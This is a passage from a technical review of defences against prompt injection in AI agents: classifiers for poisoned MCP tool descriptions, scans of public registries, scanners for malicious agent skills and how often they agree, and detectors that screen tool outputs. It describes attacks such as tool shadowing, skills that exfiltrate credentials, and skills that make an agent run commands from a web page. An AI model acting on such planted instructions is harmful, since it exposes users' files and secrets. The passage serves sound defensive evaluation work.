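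Only about half of the sessions in the corpus involve a tampered server. In the other 2,068, the attack came through a file, a web page, the agent's stored memory or the user's prompt, and there was no server description to scan. The same paper's behaviour monitors, which read system activity as well as text, caught most of the tampered-server attacks that the scanner missed.

### Classifiers trained on descriptions

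If rules fail because they depend on exact phrases, a classifier that learns from examples might do better. Mattsson and colleagues trained three: BERT, a small pretrained language model; a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence in both directions; and a support vector classifier. The last is the simplest, and here it separates texts by their words, weighted by how distinctive each word is.

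They took 485 poisoned descriptions from MCPTox and collected benign ones from the public code of popular servers, including some by Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian, for a total of 1,440. They set aside about a tenth for the final test (48 malicious and 94 benign) so that no paraphrase of a test description could end up in training. They then enlarged the training set with paraphrases, made by translating its descriptions into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Korean and back into English.

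All three classifiers got every test item right. They caught all 48 attacks and raised no false alarms.

Mattsson and colleagues split the data by description and did not hold out any attack type. They used the same split for a second task, in which the classifiers had to name the type of attack, which only makes sense if the training data contains examples of each type. The test therefore shows that the classifiers recognise new examples of familiar attack types, but not how they would handle an unfamiliar type.

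A more basic problem is that every malicious description came from MCPTox and every benign one from public code, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the source. The support vector classifier's perfect score makes this more plausible, because vocabulary alone was enough to separate the two groups. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been trivial for these models, and that the models would struggle with a malicious description very different from the training data.

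Words such as "must", "should" and "will" pushed BERT towards classifying a description as malicious, while "get", "list" and "details" pushed it towards benign. Dangerous-sounding words such as "delete" and "execute" were not among the strongest signals. BERT seems to have learned to tell poisoned descriptions from benign ones by whether they contain orders or describe what a tool returns.

Benign tool descriptions also contain instructions, because they explain how to use the tool. A database tool's description may include an instruction to list the tables before querying them. The simple scanner had trouble with references to sibling tools for the same reason. The detector described earlier that flags any text containing an instruction would probably do badly on descriptions, even if it worked well on tool outputs. A classifier for descriptions needs many benign examples that contain firm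 instructions, and it has to learn which instructions don't fit the tool's purpose.

A perfect score on 142 items also does not rule out errors. With no false alarms among 94 benign descriptions, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with all 48 attacks caught, the true detection rate could be as low as 94%. Those limits apply to descriptions from the same sources, and performance on others could be worse.

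Even an accurate classifier can fail to stop an attack if it runs too late. Mattsson and colleagues built theirs into a program that checks a tool's description just before the agent calls that tool. This is too late to stop shadowing or the MCPTox attacks, because the program would inspect only the legitimate tool's clean description and let the call go ahead. To stop these attacks, the classifier has to check the whole tool list before the model sees any of it.

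### Few poisoned descriptions in public registries

In the summer of 2025, Li and Gao searched four public registries for suspicious tool descriptions. Their filter looked for phrases that tell the model to disregard earlier instructions and for labels that draw its attention, such as a tag marking a passage as important. They then examined the matches by hand.

Six suspicious cases were identified among the 8,484 tools in the registry mcp.so. Four were demonstrations published to show how tool poisoning works. The other two came from apparently honest servers whose descriptions told the model to call another tool by name. One of these was an email tool whose description told the model to mark messages as handled afterwards, and the model could call the wrong tool if another server offered one with the same name. None of the six was clearly an attack on users. Across all four registries there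 were 18 suspicious cases, most of them also demonstrations.

It is slightly unclear whether the figure of 8,484 counts tools or servers. Li and Gao describe it as the number of tools, but they also divide a count of vulnerable servers by it to get a percentage. If it is the number of servers, the rate per description is even lower. However, their filter, like Cisco's rules, depends on stock phrases and would miss a poisoned description that reads like an ordinary request. The six cases are therefore only the obvious ones, and the true number could be higher.

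Even if all six counted as attacks, the base rate would be about 7 in 10,000. A scanner with the detection and false-positive rates that Shaikh and Montaruli measured would catch two or three of the six and flag about 610 benign entries. About one alarm in 230 would be real, a precision of 0.4%. If poisoned descriptions were ten times as common, precision would be only about 4%.

Even a scanner that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about 0.07% for half of its alarms to be real. To show that a scanner has a rate that low, a tester would need to run it on more than 4,000 benign descriptions without a false alarm, whereas the tests described above used 125 and 94.

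Low precision is less of a problem here than at runtime, because a user has a limited number of tools and their descriptions rarely need rechecking. With a false alarm rate of 7.2%, a user with 50 tools would see three or four false alarms. If the client pins each description after she reviews it, she won't see those alarms again until the text changes. A registry could reasonably have staff read 610 flagged descriptions, and could use an LLM judge to sort them first. A detector that screens tool outputs lacks this advantage, because most calls return text that nobody has reviewed.

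## Static scanning of agent skills

Poisoned tool descriptions seem to be rare in public registries, but malicious skills are not. The security firm Koi Research found that 341 (12%) of the 2,857 skills it audited on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, were malicious. It called the campaign ClawHavoc. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) cites another analysis that documented 1,184 malicious packages.

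The ClawHavoc skills included deceptive installation steps, obscured shell commands, and programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer. These are familiar kinds of malware, and antivirus software may recognise them. It is much less likely to recognise an instruction in ordinary English to send the user's files somewhere, so a skill scanner has to look for such instructions as well as malware.

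### What a skill scanner has to read

Unlike a tool description, a skill can span several files. The main file, SKILL.md, contains a name and description, followed by the instructions. The skill may also include scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent keeps the name and description in its context and loads the instructions only when a task needs them.

An attack can sit in one of these files or depend on several. Suppose the trip-planning skill has a script that uploads a file to a server so the user can share an itinerary. The script becomes harmful if the instructions tell the agent to give it the user's saved passwords instead. A scanner that checked only the script would find an ordinary upload in both cases. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) cites a study of credential leaks in skills in which 76.3% of cases required analysing the description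 and the program logic together.

Many skills contain no code. Koc and colleagues found code files in only 10% of 67,453 ClawHub skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44% of the ClawHub skills collected for the study earlier in the year, but in only 12% to 16% of skills from other sources. A skill without scripts can still be dangerous, because the agent can run commands itself. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a skill whose instructions have the agent run commands from a web page, which lets the page's author control the agent.

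Whoever wrote such a skill may have meant no harm. Gandhi and colleagues call a skill vulnerable if it contains an unintended weakness and malicious if its author deliberately made it harmful. A scanner that flags a vulnerable skill has found a real risk, but a test that labels only malicious skills as positive will count that flag as a false alarm.

Two skills that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. In another example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies the user's login keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by a different author uploads recent files from that folder. Most scanners examine one skill at a time and would find nothing wrong with either. Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that traces what skills pass to one another through shared files, settings and the agent's context. On 1,325 test sets of skills, it had 98.7% precision and a detection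 rate of 99.6%. Among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, it found only two problems of this kind.

### How SkillSpector scans a skill

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is an open-source scanner that checks a skill before the user installs it. It accepts a folder, a zip file or a repository address. NVIDIA's *scanning agent skills* guide lists checks for problems that range from dangerous code to tool poisoning. The trip-planning skill shows what the main checks can find.

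The scanner first parses each script into a syntax tree, which represents the program as nested operations and their arguments. It then searches the tree for risky operations, such as running a piece of text as code. This works better than searching the script for a particular string because the tree leaves out spacing and comments, but legitimate programs also use risky operations.

In taint tracking, the scanner marks a value that comes from a sensitive source, such as a password file, and follows it through the program's variables and functions. If the value reaches a network request, the scanner reports the path. This would expose a trip-planning script that opened the password file and uploaded it. It would miss the version in which the instructions tell the agent which file to upload, because part of that path is in prose rather than code.

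SkillSpector also compares files with YARA signatures of known malware and looks up the skill's dependencies in OSV.dev, a public database of software vulnerabilities. It searches the skill's instructions for text patterns that suggest prompt injection, excessive permissions and similar problems. The user can then add a review by a language model, which may recognise a harmful request that no pattern matches.

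Finally, the scanner combines its findings into a score from 0 to 100, according to *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners*, which compares SkillSpector with Cisco's tool. A high score produces the recommendation "do not install".

That recommendation can be too strong. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files, using a login session already on the computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum score of 100, but ClawHub's own review judged it clean. The score reflects how much harm a skill could do with the access it has, and some useful skills need a lot of access. The score is still somewhat informative, averaging 22 for skills that ClawHub judged clean and 59 for those it judged suspicious.

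### VirusTotal and Cisco's Skill Scanner

VirusTotal, a much older kind of service, submits each file to about seventy antivirus engines and reports how many flag it. It also checks web addresses against lists of known malicious ones. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, point out that VirusTotal gives no verdict of its own, so a registry has to decide how many flags make a skill suspicious. VirusTotal is well suited to detecting the password stealers in ClawHavoc, but it is of little use against a skill that contains only a harmful request in English.

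Cisco's *Skill Scanner* is closer to SkillSpector. It combines text patterns, YARA rules, data tracking and an optional LLM judge, then runs a further analysis step meant to remove false alarms. Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* adds that the scanner examines every bundled file, follows data through chains of shell commands and checks the integrity of compiled Python files, which can behave differently from the readable source code beside them.

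SkillSpector and Skill Scanner therefore use much the same methods. Any differences in their results probably come from their rules, their alarm thresholds and the language models they use for the optional review.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

ClawHub runs several scanners on the same skills. Koc and colleagues took a snapshot of the registry on 31 May 2026 and compared SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a static checker that uses code and text patterns. SkillSpector flagged 49% of the skills, VirusTotal 8% and the static checker 7%. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 82% had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had flags from all three.

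The share of skills on which two scanners agree is a poor measure here. If both flag very few skills, they will agree on most of the registry even when they never flag the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The counts for VirusTotal and the static checker illustrate how kappa works.

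| | Static checker flags | Static checker doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flags | 586 | 4,639 | 5,225 |
| VirusTotal doesn't flag | 3,848 | 58,380 | 62,228 |
| Total | 4,434 | 63,019 | 67,453 |

The two scanners agree on 87.42% of skills (both flagged 586 and both passed 58,380), but most of that agreement would be expected by chance. If each had flagged as many skills as it did, but at random, both would have flagged 0.51% of the registry and both would have passed 86.19%, for an expected agreement of 86.70%. Kappa is therefore (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670), or 0.054. SkillSpector's kappa is 0.045 with VirusTotal and 0.082 with the static checker.

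The maximum possible kappa is low when two scanners flag at very different rates, so these three values aren't equally informative. SkillSpector flagged more than six times as many skills as VirusTotal. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their kappa would have been only 0.16. VirusTotal and the static checker flagged at similar rates and could have reached 0.91, so their kappa of 0.054 is the clearest evidence of disagreement in the data.

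### Different targets or plain error

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners' results differ because they look for different things. Their main evidence is the 206 skills that the registry labelled malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of these (72.8%) and SkillSpector only 14 (6.8%). Among the 25,504 skills labelled suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%.

However, the verdict depends partly on the scanners. It comes from ClawScan, an automated review in which a language model reads all three scanners' results along with information about the skill's origin. A VirusTotal alarm can therefore contribute to the malicious verdict that VirusTotal is then scored against, so 72.8% is not a true detection rate. ClawScan doesn't simply copy VirusTotal, since it cleared 1,847 of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged. But the data don't show how many of the 150 it would have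 called malicious without seeing VirusTotal's alarm.

Koc and colleagues attribute SkillSpector's low figure of 6.8% to malware in bundled code, which SkillSpector mostly didn't examine in this setup. Circularity doesn't explain the figure, because ClawScan reads SkillSpector's results too. Missing results could also contribute, since the count treats a failed or absent scan as "not flagged" and 1,247 skills in the dataset had no usable SkillSpector result. The 6.8% may therefore reflect how the registry ran the tool as much as the tool itself. Four of the paper's six authors work at NVIDIA, which is another reason to want an outside check on the claim that the disagreement doesn't come from faults in the scanners.

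Xiong and Zhang provide such a check, using human reviewers. They compared results from an LLM scanner, a static checker and VirusTotal on 61,990 ClawHub listings, and the three disagreed on 23,702. The LLM scanner may not be SkillSpector, because it flagged a little over a third of the registry, while SkillSpector flagged about half. The researchers then found 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, and two reviewers labelled 180 of them without seeing the scanners' results. The rates below are weighted to represent all 276.

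| Scanner | Precision | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 67.4% | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Static checker | 74.8% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 15.5% |

The reviewers were asked to flag any definite concern that deserved a person's attention, including risks to privacy or money, so their standard was much broader than malice. If each scanner were reliable about its own kind of risk, the reviewers should have confirmed most of its flags, but they confirmed only about half of VirusTotal's and two thirds of the LLM scanner's. They also flagged 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed. Error clearly accounts for a good part of the disagreement.

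This test may be a little unfair to VirusTotal, because the reviewers might not have recognised a file or web address that an antivirus company knew from earlier attacks. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for VirusTotal's precision is wide (39% to 63%), and the intervals for the other two scanners overlap too much to rank them.

Some disagreements between scanners arise because they look for different things. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examined 954 popular skills from skills.sh, a catalogue that mostly points to GitHub repositories. Snyk's scanner had flagged 326 of them. In 263 cases it warned that the skill reads third-party content, and for 169 skills this was its only warning. A skill that summarises web pages would trigger this warning simply because it reads them. Without this rule and a similarly broad one about external dependencies, Snyk would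 have flagged only 61 skills. Whether Snyk agrees with another scanner therefore depends largely on whether the tester counts these warnings.

But scanners with similar targets also disagree. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh: Snyk, Socket, Agent Trust Hub, Cisco's Skill Scanner and their own analyser based on GPT-5.3. The GPT analyser flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, which is not much more than chance, since it flagged 27% of all the skills.sh skills it scanned. Cisco's scanner flagged only 10.2% of the skills that the GPT analyser flagged.

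At least one of the five scanners flagged each of 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33 of them. Cisco's scanner and the GPT analyser both look for malicious behaviour in the skill as a whole, so different targets don't easily explain their low overlap. Different thresholds and ordinary mistakes seem more likely causes.

### Checking a skill against its repository

Many skills are part of a larger software project, and the project can help explain what they do. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks alarming by itself, but less so in the repository of a tool for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether this context would help identify false alarms.

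The study evaluated a random sample of 2,887 skill and repository pairs, drawn from skills that both Cisco's scanner and the study's own GPT analyser had flagged as high risk. A language model read excerpts from the skill, the repository's README and up to three other files, then judged whether the skill fitted the repository and whether the repository itself looked malicious. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. If this is even roughly right, a skill flagged by both scanners was still very unlikely to be malicious.

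The 0.52% is the share of these skills, 15 in all, that matched their project and whose project looked suspicious. The share that are malicious may differ, because this definition excludes harmful skills added to honest projects. The model also saw only a small part of each repository, and an attacker can write a reassuring README.

Two researchers examined 18 repositories from the flagged set by hand and judged all of them benign. That supports the general finding, but the sample is small enough that the true share of malicious repositories could be as high as 15%. A benign repository can also come under someone else's control. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have claimed.

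The method costs about one cent per skill, which is cheap enough for a registry to use. It doesn't work for skills uploaded directly to ClawHub, because there is no GitHub repository to compare them with.

### Tests on labelled skills

Agreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, so researchers also test them on skills already known to be malicious or benign. Mecca and colleagues built a set of such skills to evaluate their own scanner, SkillSecurer. They took 20 benign skills and had a language model make nine malicious versions of each, every version with a different type of attack, such as data theft, credential exposure or privilege escalation. This gave 180 malicious skills, with a record of exactly what the model had added.

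The record can be used to measure whether the scanner flagged the skill at all and whether any of its findings concerned the added attack. The results below include ranges because some findings were too vague to match to the added attack with certainty. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source security platform with an LLM-based skill scanner, was especially hard to score for this reason.

| Scanner | Language model | Flagged the skill | Found the added attack |
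|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | None | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| SkillSpector | None | 40.6% | 25.0–26.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| SkillSpector | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 53.9–93.9% |
| SkillSecurer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |

Adding a strong language model mattered far more than the choice of scanner. The two measurements, flagging a skill and finding the attack in it, can also differ widely. On 165 attacks from Skill-Inject, an independent collection, SkillSpector without a model flagged 80% of the skills but found the attack in only about 30%. Most of its apparent detections were flags for something else in the skill.

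SkillSecurer's perfect score may partly reflect the choice of base skills. Mecca and colleagues took all 20 from skills in which SkillSecurer, their own scanner, had found no problems. However, it also scored 100% on Skill-Inject. Neither set includes benign skills, so neither can be used to measure the false-positive rate.

Mecca and colleagues separately ran SkillSecurer on 130 skills that were probably benign. It flagged 45 of them (34.6%), with 87 findings. Human reviewers confirmed 74 of the findings as real weaknesses but saw no sign of malice in any. The researchers compare the 14.9% of findings that reviewers rejected with false-positive rates of 42.4% for SkillSpector and 84.0% for Skill Scanner on SkillTrustBench, a labelled collection of 5,520 skills. This comparison favours SkillSecurer because the other two rates are percentages of skills, and SkillSecurer's rate would be 34.6%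 on that basis.

Truong-Le and colleagues tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Cisco's Skill Scanner without a language model caught 73 of the malicious skills (91%) but also flagged 33 of the benign ones (55%). General-purpose YARA rules caught as many malicious skills but flagged 82% of the benign ones. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a scanner for ordinary software packages, flagged 28% of the benign skills but caught only a third of the malicious ones.

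Cisco's scanner without a model has a detection rate of 91% in one study and 7% in the other. Truong-Le and colleagues used existing collections of malicious skills, while Mecca and colleagues had a model write attacks to fit each skill. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because a scanner that flags 55% of benign skills should have flagged about half of the 180 modified ones, whatever the attacks looked like. The base skills, the scanner's version or its settings must also have differed.

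Adding a language model doesn't always help. When Truong-Le and colleagues added Qwen3:8B, a small model they ran on their own hardware, to Cisco's scanner, it caught five fewer attacks and flagged seven more benign skills. Some of the flagged skills may have been wrongly labelled benign, because not all the benign skills had been checked for security problems.

Other scanners' results also depend on the model they use. In Mecca and colleagues' comparison, the share of attacks that scanners flagged fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Claude Sonnet 5. AI-Infra-Guard's false-positive rate ranges from 1.20% to 18.67% depending on the judging model.

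Another way to reduce false alarms is to require evidence for each finding. In Gandhi and colleagues' scanner, a second model call checks each suspected problem against the skill's files. It has to quote evidence that the behaviour exists, that untrusted content can influence it and that the result would exceed what the user authorised. The scanner then discards any quotation it can't match to the files. This step cut the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6% while keeping the detection rate at 96%.

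These figures come from the scanner's own developers, but they also tested it on real repositories, where three analysts confirmed 53 of its 59 findings. A high detection rate on known attacks may still not last, because in a 2026 test, disguised versions of known malicious skills got past most static scanners.

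## Text detectors that screen tool outputs

Text detectors can screen the tool outputs that static scanners don't examine, but false alarms are the main obstacle to using them. Some detectors flag almost no benign outputs, while several well-known ones flag about 30%, enough to interrupt more than half of an agent's tasks.

### From tool output to verdict

In an example Liu takes from AgentDojo, a user asks a banking agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a record with one short message confirming the change.

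The application first serialises the record, which means writing it out as a string of text. AgentDojo uses YAML, while τ-bench uses JSON, which has more brackets and quotation marks. The detector reads the whole string, including the field names and punctuation.

The detector then converts the string into tokens and computes a score. PIGuard, which was designed to reduce over-defence, gave the password confirmation the maximum score of 1.00. The default threshold is 0.5, so PIGuard flagged it. Dropping the output or stopping the task would have inconvenienced a user who wasn't under attack, and a higher threshold wouldn't have prevented the false alarm.

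Most of the fifteen detectors in Liu's evaluation accept at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and none accepts more than 2,048, so longer outputs have to be truncated or split. Liu followed each developer's documentation, which for most detectors meant cutting off the excess. In a deployment that does the same, anything after the cut reaches the agent unchecked. Meta's Prompt Guard models avoid this by splitting the text into chunks of 512 tokens, and Liu used the highest chunk score for the whole output. Sheltron, a small detector released in 2026, reads overlapping windows, so an instruction that straddles the end of one window may fall entirely within the next.

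Using the highest score means flagging the output if any of its chunks is over the threshold. If the output has m chunks, each with a false-positive rate of f, and the errors are independent, then

FPR for the whole output = 1 − (1 − f)^m.

A web page of 10,000 tokens makes 20 chunks. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of benign chunks (f = 1%), the formula predicts that it would flag 18% of benign pages of that length. Keeping the rate for whole pages at 1% would require an f of about 0.05%. The true rate is probably lower than the formula suggests, because the chunks of one page resemble each other and the detector's errors on them tend to coincide. The rate can't fall below f, its value if the detector always flags either all of a benign page's chunks or none, or rise above m × f, where m is the number of chunks.

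The calculation is the same as for blocked tasks, and the two effects compound. If an agent reads 20 such pages, the detector has 400 chances to raise a false alarm. Even at f = 0.1%, the detector would interrupt 33% of those tasks if its errors were independent. A false-positive rate measured on short texts can therefore greatly understate false alarms for an agent that reads long documents.

### Three ways to compute the score

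Most text detectors are fine-tuned classifiers, LLM judges or activation probes. All three produce a score between 0 and 1 that can be written as σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x can be any number, but they obtain x in different ways.

Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI's detectors and PIGuard are fine-tuned text classifiers. The developer starts with a small pretrained language model and adds a final layer that produces two numbers for each text, z_injection and z_benign. Training on labelled examples adjusts the model so that the number for the correct label tends to be higher. The score is

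e^(z_injection) / (e^(z_injection) + e^(z_benign)) = σ(z_injection − z_benign).

A classifier of this kind relies on the patterns that separated injections from benign text in its training data, rather than on a written definition of prompt injection, so it can flag an unfamiliar kind of benign text as an injection. Its advantage is that it takes little compute to run. The detectors in Liu's evaluation have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and many have fewer than 300 million.

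An LLM judge needs no training, because the developer writes the question as a prompt. Liu's prompt asks whether the tool's data contains text that tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't request. It also instructs the model to answer "No" if the data only describes a procedure or contains ordinary requests between people. Liu doesn't wait for a written answer, but reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the first word of its reply:

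score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum excludes the 0.2 that went to other words. Language models, like the classifier, compute probabilities from exponentials, so the score also equals σ(ℓ_Yes − ℓ_No), where ℓ is the model's raw score for each word. The judge is in effect a classifier that uses two words already in its vocabulary as labels.

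A judge can screen a tool's output with or without seeing the user's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the items on her to-do list, which is stored in a file. A judge that sees only the file has good reason to flag it, because it consists entirely of instructions. If the judge also sees her request, it can recognise that she asked for those actions. Liu's judges always received the request, so the evaluation doesn't show how much it helped them. Sheltron could be tested both ways, and adding the request raised its false-positive rate from 10.6% to 26.0% on AgentDojo outputs and from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench outputs. This is weak evidence against giving judges the request, because Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe including it and its developers may never have trained Sheltron to use it.

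An activation probe reads a language model's internal state instead of the text. As the model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, and the hidden state of a late token depends on everything before it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, takes the hidden state h from the last layer, at the token that ends the user's message, and computes

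score = σ(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, w·h is the sum of each weight times the corresponding number in h, and b is a constant. Fomin fits w and b to labelled examples by logistic regression and leaves the language model unchanged. The choice of which token h comes from can matter a great deal. On one collection of email attacks that the probe hadn't trained on, it caught 71% of the attacks, but only 29% when h came from the very end of the prompt instead.

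| Design | What the developer prepares | Cost per tool output | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Labelled examples, used to train a small model | One pass through a small model | The text |
| LLM judge | A prompt | One pass through a large model (7 or 8 billion parameters in Liu's tests) | The text, plus token probabilities if the threshold is to be adjustable |
| Activation probe | Labelled examples, used to fit one weight per activation | Almost nothing if the agent's model is already reading the text | The model's hidden states |

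The probe needs little extra compute only when it runs on the agent's own model, which commercial APIs generally don't allow. Fomin suggests probing a smaller open model that runs beside the agent's model, but then each tool output needs a full pass through the second model, much as it would with a judge. A probe on the agent's own model produces its score only after that model has read the suspicious text, so the application has to hold back the agent's next action until it has the score.

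DataSentinel instead instructs a separate language model to repeat a secret word and ignore whatever follows, then adds the tool output. If the reply lacks the secret word, something in the output has probably diverted the model, so DataSentinel flags the output. According to Liu, the developers fine-tuned this model in a minimax game, optimising the detector and simulated attacks against each other.

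### How much a judge depends on its prompt

Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, with four prompts, on 10,054 texts from three collections of indirect injections and three of benign text. The last column of the table uses the base rate from the earlier example, one attack per thousand items.

| Prompt | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
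| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Question with three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |

Some of this variation comes from how readily each prompt leads the model to flag text. With the security-analyst prompt, the judge caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged 40.6% of the ordinary instructions from OpenOrca and 91.1% of the benign emails from BIPIA, so an email assistant could hardly function if this judge screened its emails.

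But the prompts also differ in quality. Compared with the plain question, naming indirect injection more than doubled the detection rate and cut the false-positive rate by almost two thirds. A fifth prompt asked the model to reason before it answered, but on the attack texts the model always ran out of space before reaching a usable verdict.

A detection rate for "an LLM judge" is therefore a result for one model with one prompt. Liu used a single prompt and acknowledges that the question in it may explain some of the judges' misses. Fomin argues that a judge can't be tuned smoothly, since each prompt gives one fixed pair of detection and false-positive rates. That is true if the application reads only the judge's written answer. With token probabilities like Liu's, a tester could set a threshold for each prompt that gives the same false-positive rate, then see which differences in detection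 remained.

Fomin's probe, which read the same model's activations, caught 68.2% of the injections at a false-positive rate of 3.4%. The judge with three examples caught 46.0% at nearly the same false-positive rate. The probe had the advantage of training on many thousands of labelled examples, although none came from the test collection. A stronger model might also make a better judge, as it did for skill scanners, so the comparison is more useful for deciding how to get the most from a small model than for assessing judges in general.

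### False alarms on ordinary tool outputs

Liu ran the fifteen detectors on the benign outputs from the clean replays of AgentDojo and τ-bench. The table shows eight of them at their default thresholds. "General text" is a mixture of business emails, educational web pages and README files from software projects.

| Detector | General text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
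|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
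| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

False alarm rates range from zero to over 90%, and Liu left out two detectors that did even worse. Both flagged every passage from the README files, and one also flagged two of five plain sentences such as a remark about nice weather.

The independence formula from earlier works well for ProtectAI v2. AgentDojo tasks have an average of 3.5 outputs, so the formula predicts that the detector would block 1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5, or about 71%, of tasks, close to the actual 69.1%. The formula is much less accurate for Prompt Guard 1, predicting that it would block 74% of tasks when the actual figure is 53.6%. Prompt Guard 1 raised slightly more false alarms than ProtectAI v2 (about 108 against 102), but they fell in only 52 tasks rather than 67. ProtectAI's first version blocked marginally more tasks than the formula predicts, because each of its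 12 false alarms fell in a different task.

An agent may still finish its task after a detector flags a tool output, if the application drops only that output and the agent doesn't need it. A banking agent, for example, could probably pay the bill without the password confirmation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured how many tasks are lost by running a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo without any attacks. The agent completed 83.0% of its tasks unprotected and 41.5% with the benchmark's own injection detector, which is a large loss even if some of the interrupted tasks can be saved.

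As an alternative to dropping the output or stopping the task, they also tested the Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites every tool output to remove suspicious instructions and keep the rest. With it, the agent completed 74.1% of its tasks when there were no attacks. In the same set of tests, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 8.0% of the time against the detector and never against the Sanitizer. A false alarm does less harm with the Sanitizer because the agent loses a sentence instead of the whole output, but every output requires a call to a language model.

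The judges in Liu's evaluation raised fewer false alarms than PIGuard or ProtectAI v2, but more than the best classifiers. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge based on Qwen2.5-7B flagged 6.7% of a second set of 585 benign AgentDojo outputs, and the one based on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 11.8%.

The best detectors in the table, Horizon-Labs and both Prompt Guard 2 models, caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, so they didn't avoid false alarms by flagging almost nothing.

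A detector that raises no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, a task with 20 outputs would have a 16% chance of being interrupted.

### Why emails and web pages are a poor guide

A detector that rarely flags emails or web pages can still flag many tool outputs. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of the emails and 0.5% of the web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of general text but less than 1% of the outputs on either benchmark.

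The detectors probably flag these outputs because they respond to the form of a text as well as its meaning. Emails and articles are made of sentences, whereas a tool output may be little more than a list of field names and values. A classifier trained on few benign examples of this kind has little basis for giving such an output a low score. Liu reports that the flagged outputs contained no instructions, so the detectors weren't reacting to suspicious requests in the data.

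Liu tested this by changing the format and keeping the content. On the second AgentDojo set, PIGuard flagged 20.0% of benign outputs in their original YAML, but only 6.7% after Liu removed the field names and left the values. Its detection rate hardly changed (73.1% before and 74.3% after). Removing web markup from the README files cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%.

Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and the choice of label had an even larger effect. It flagged 85.6% of benign τ-bench outputs when they were labelled "other" and 4.4% when they were labelled as tool results.

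These improvements take little effort, but they don't turn an unsuitable detector into a good one. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still missed nearly all the AgentDojo attacks after Liu removed the field names.

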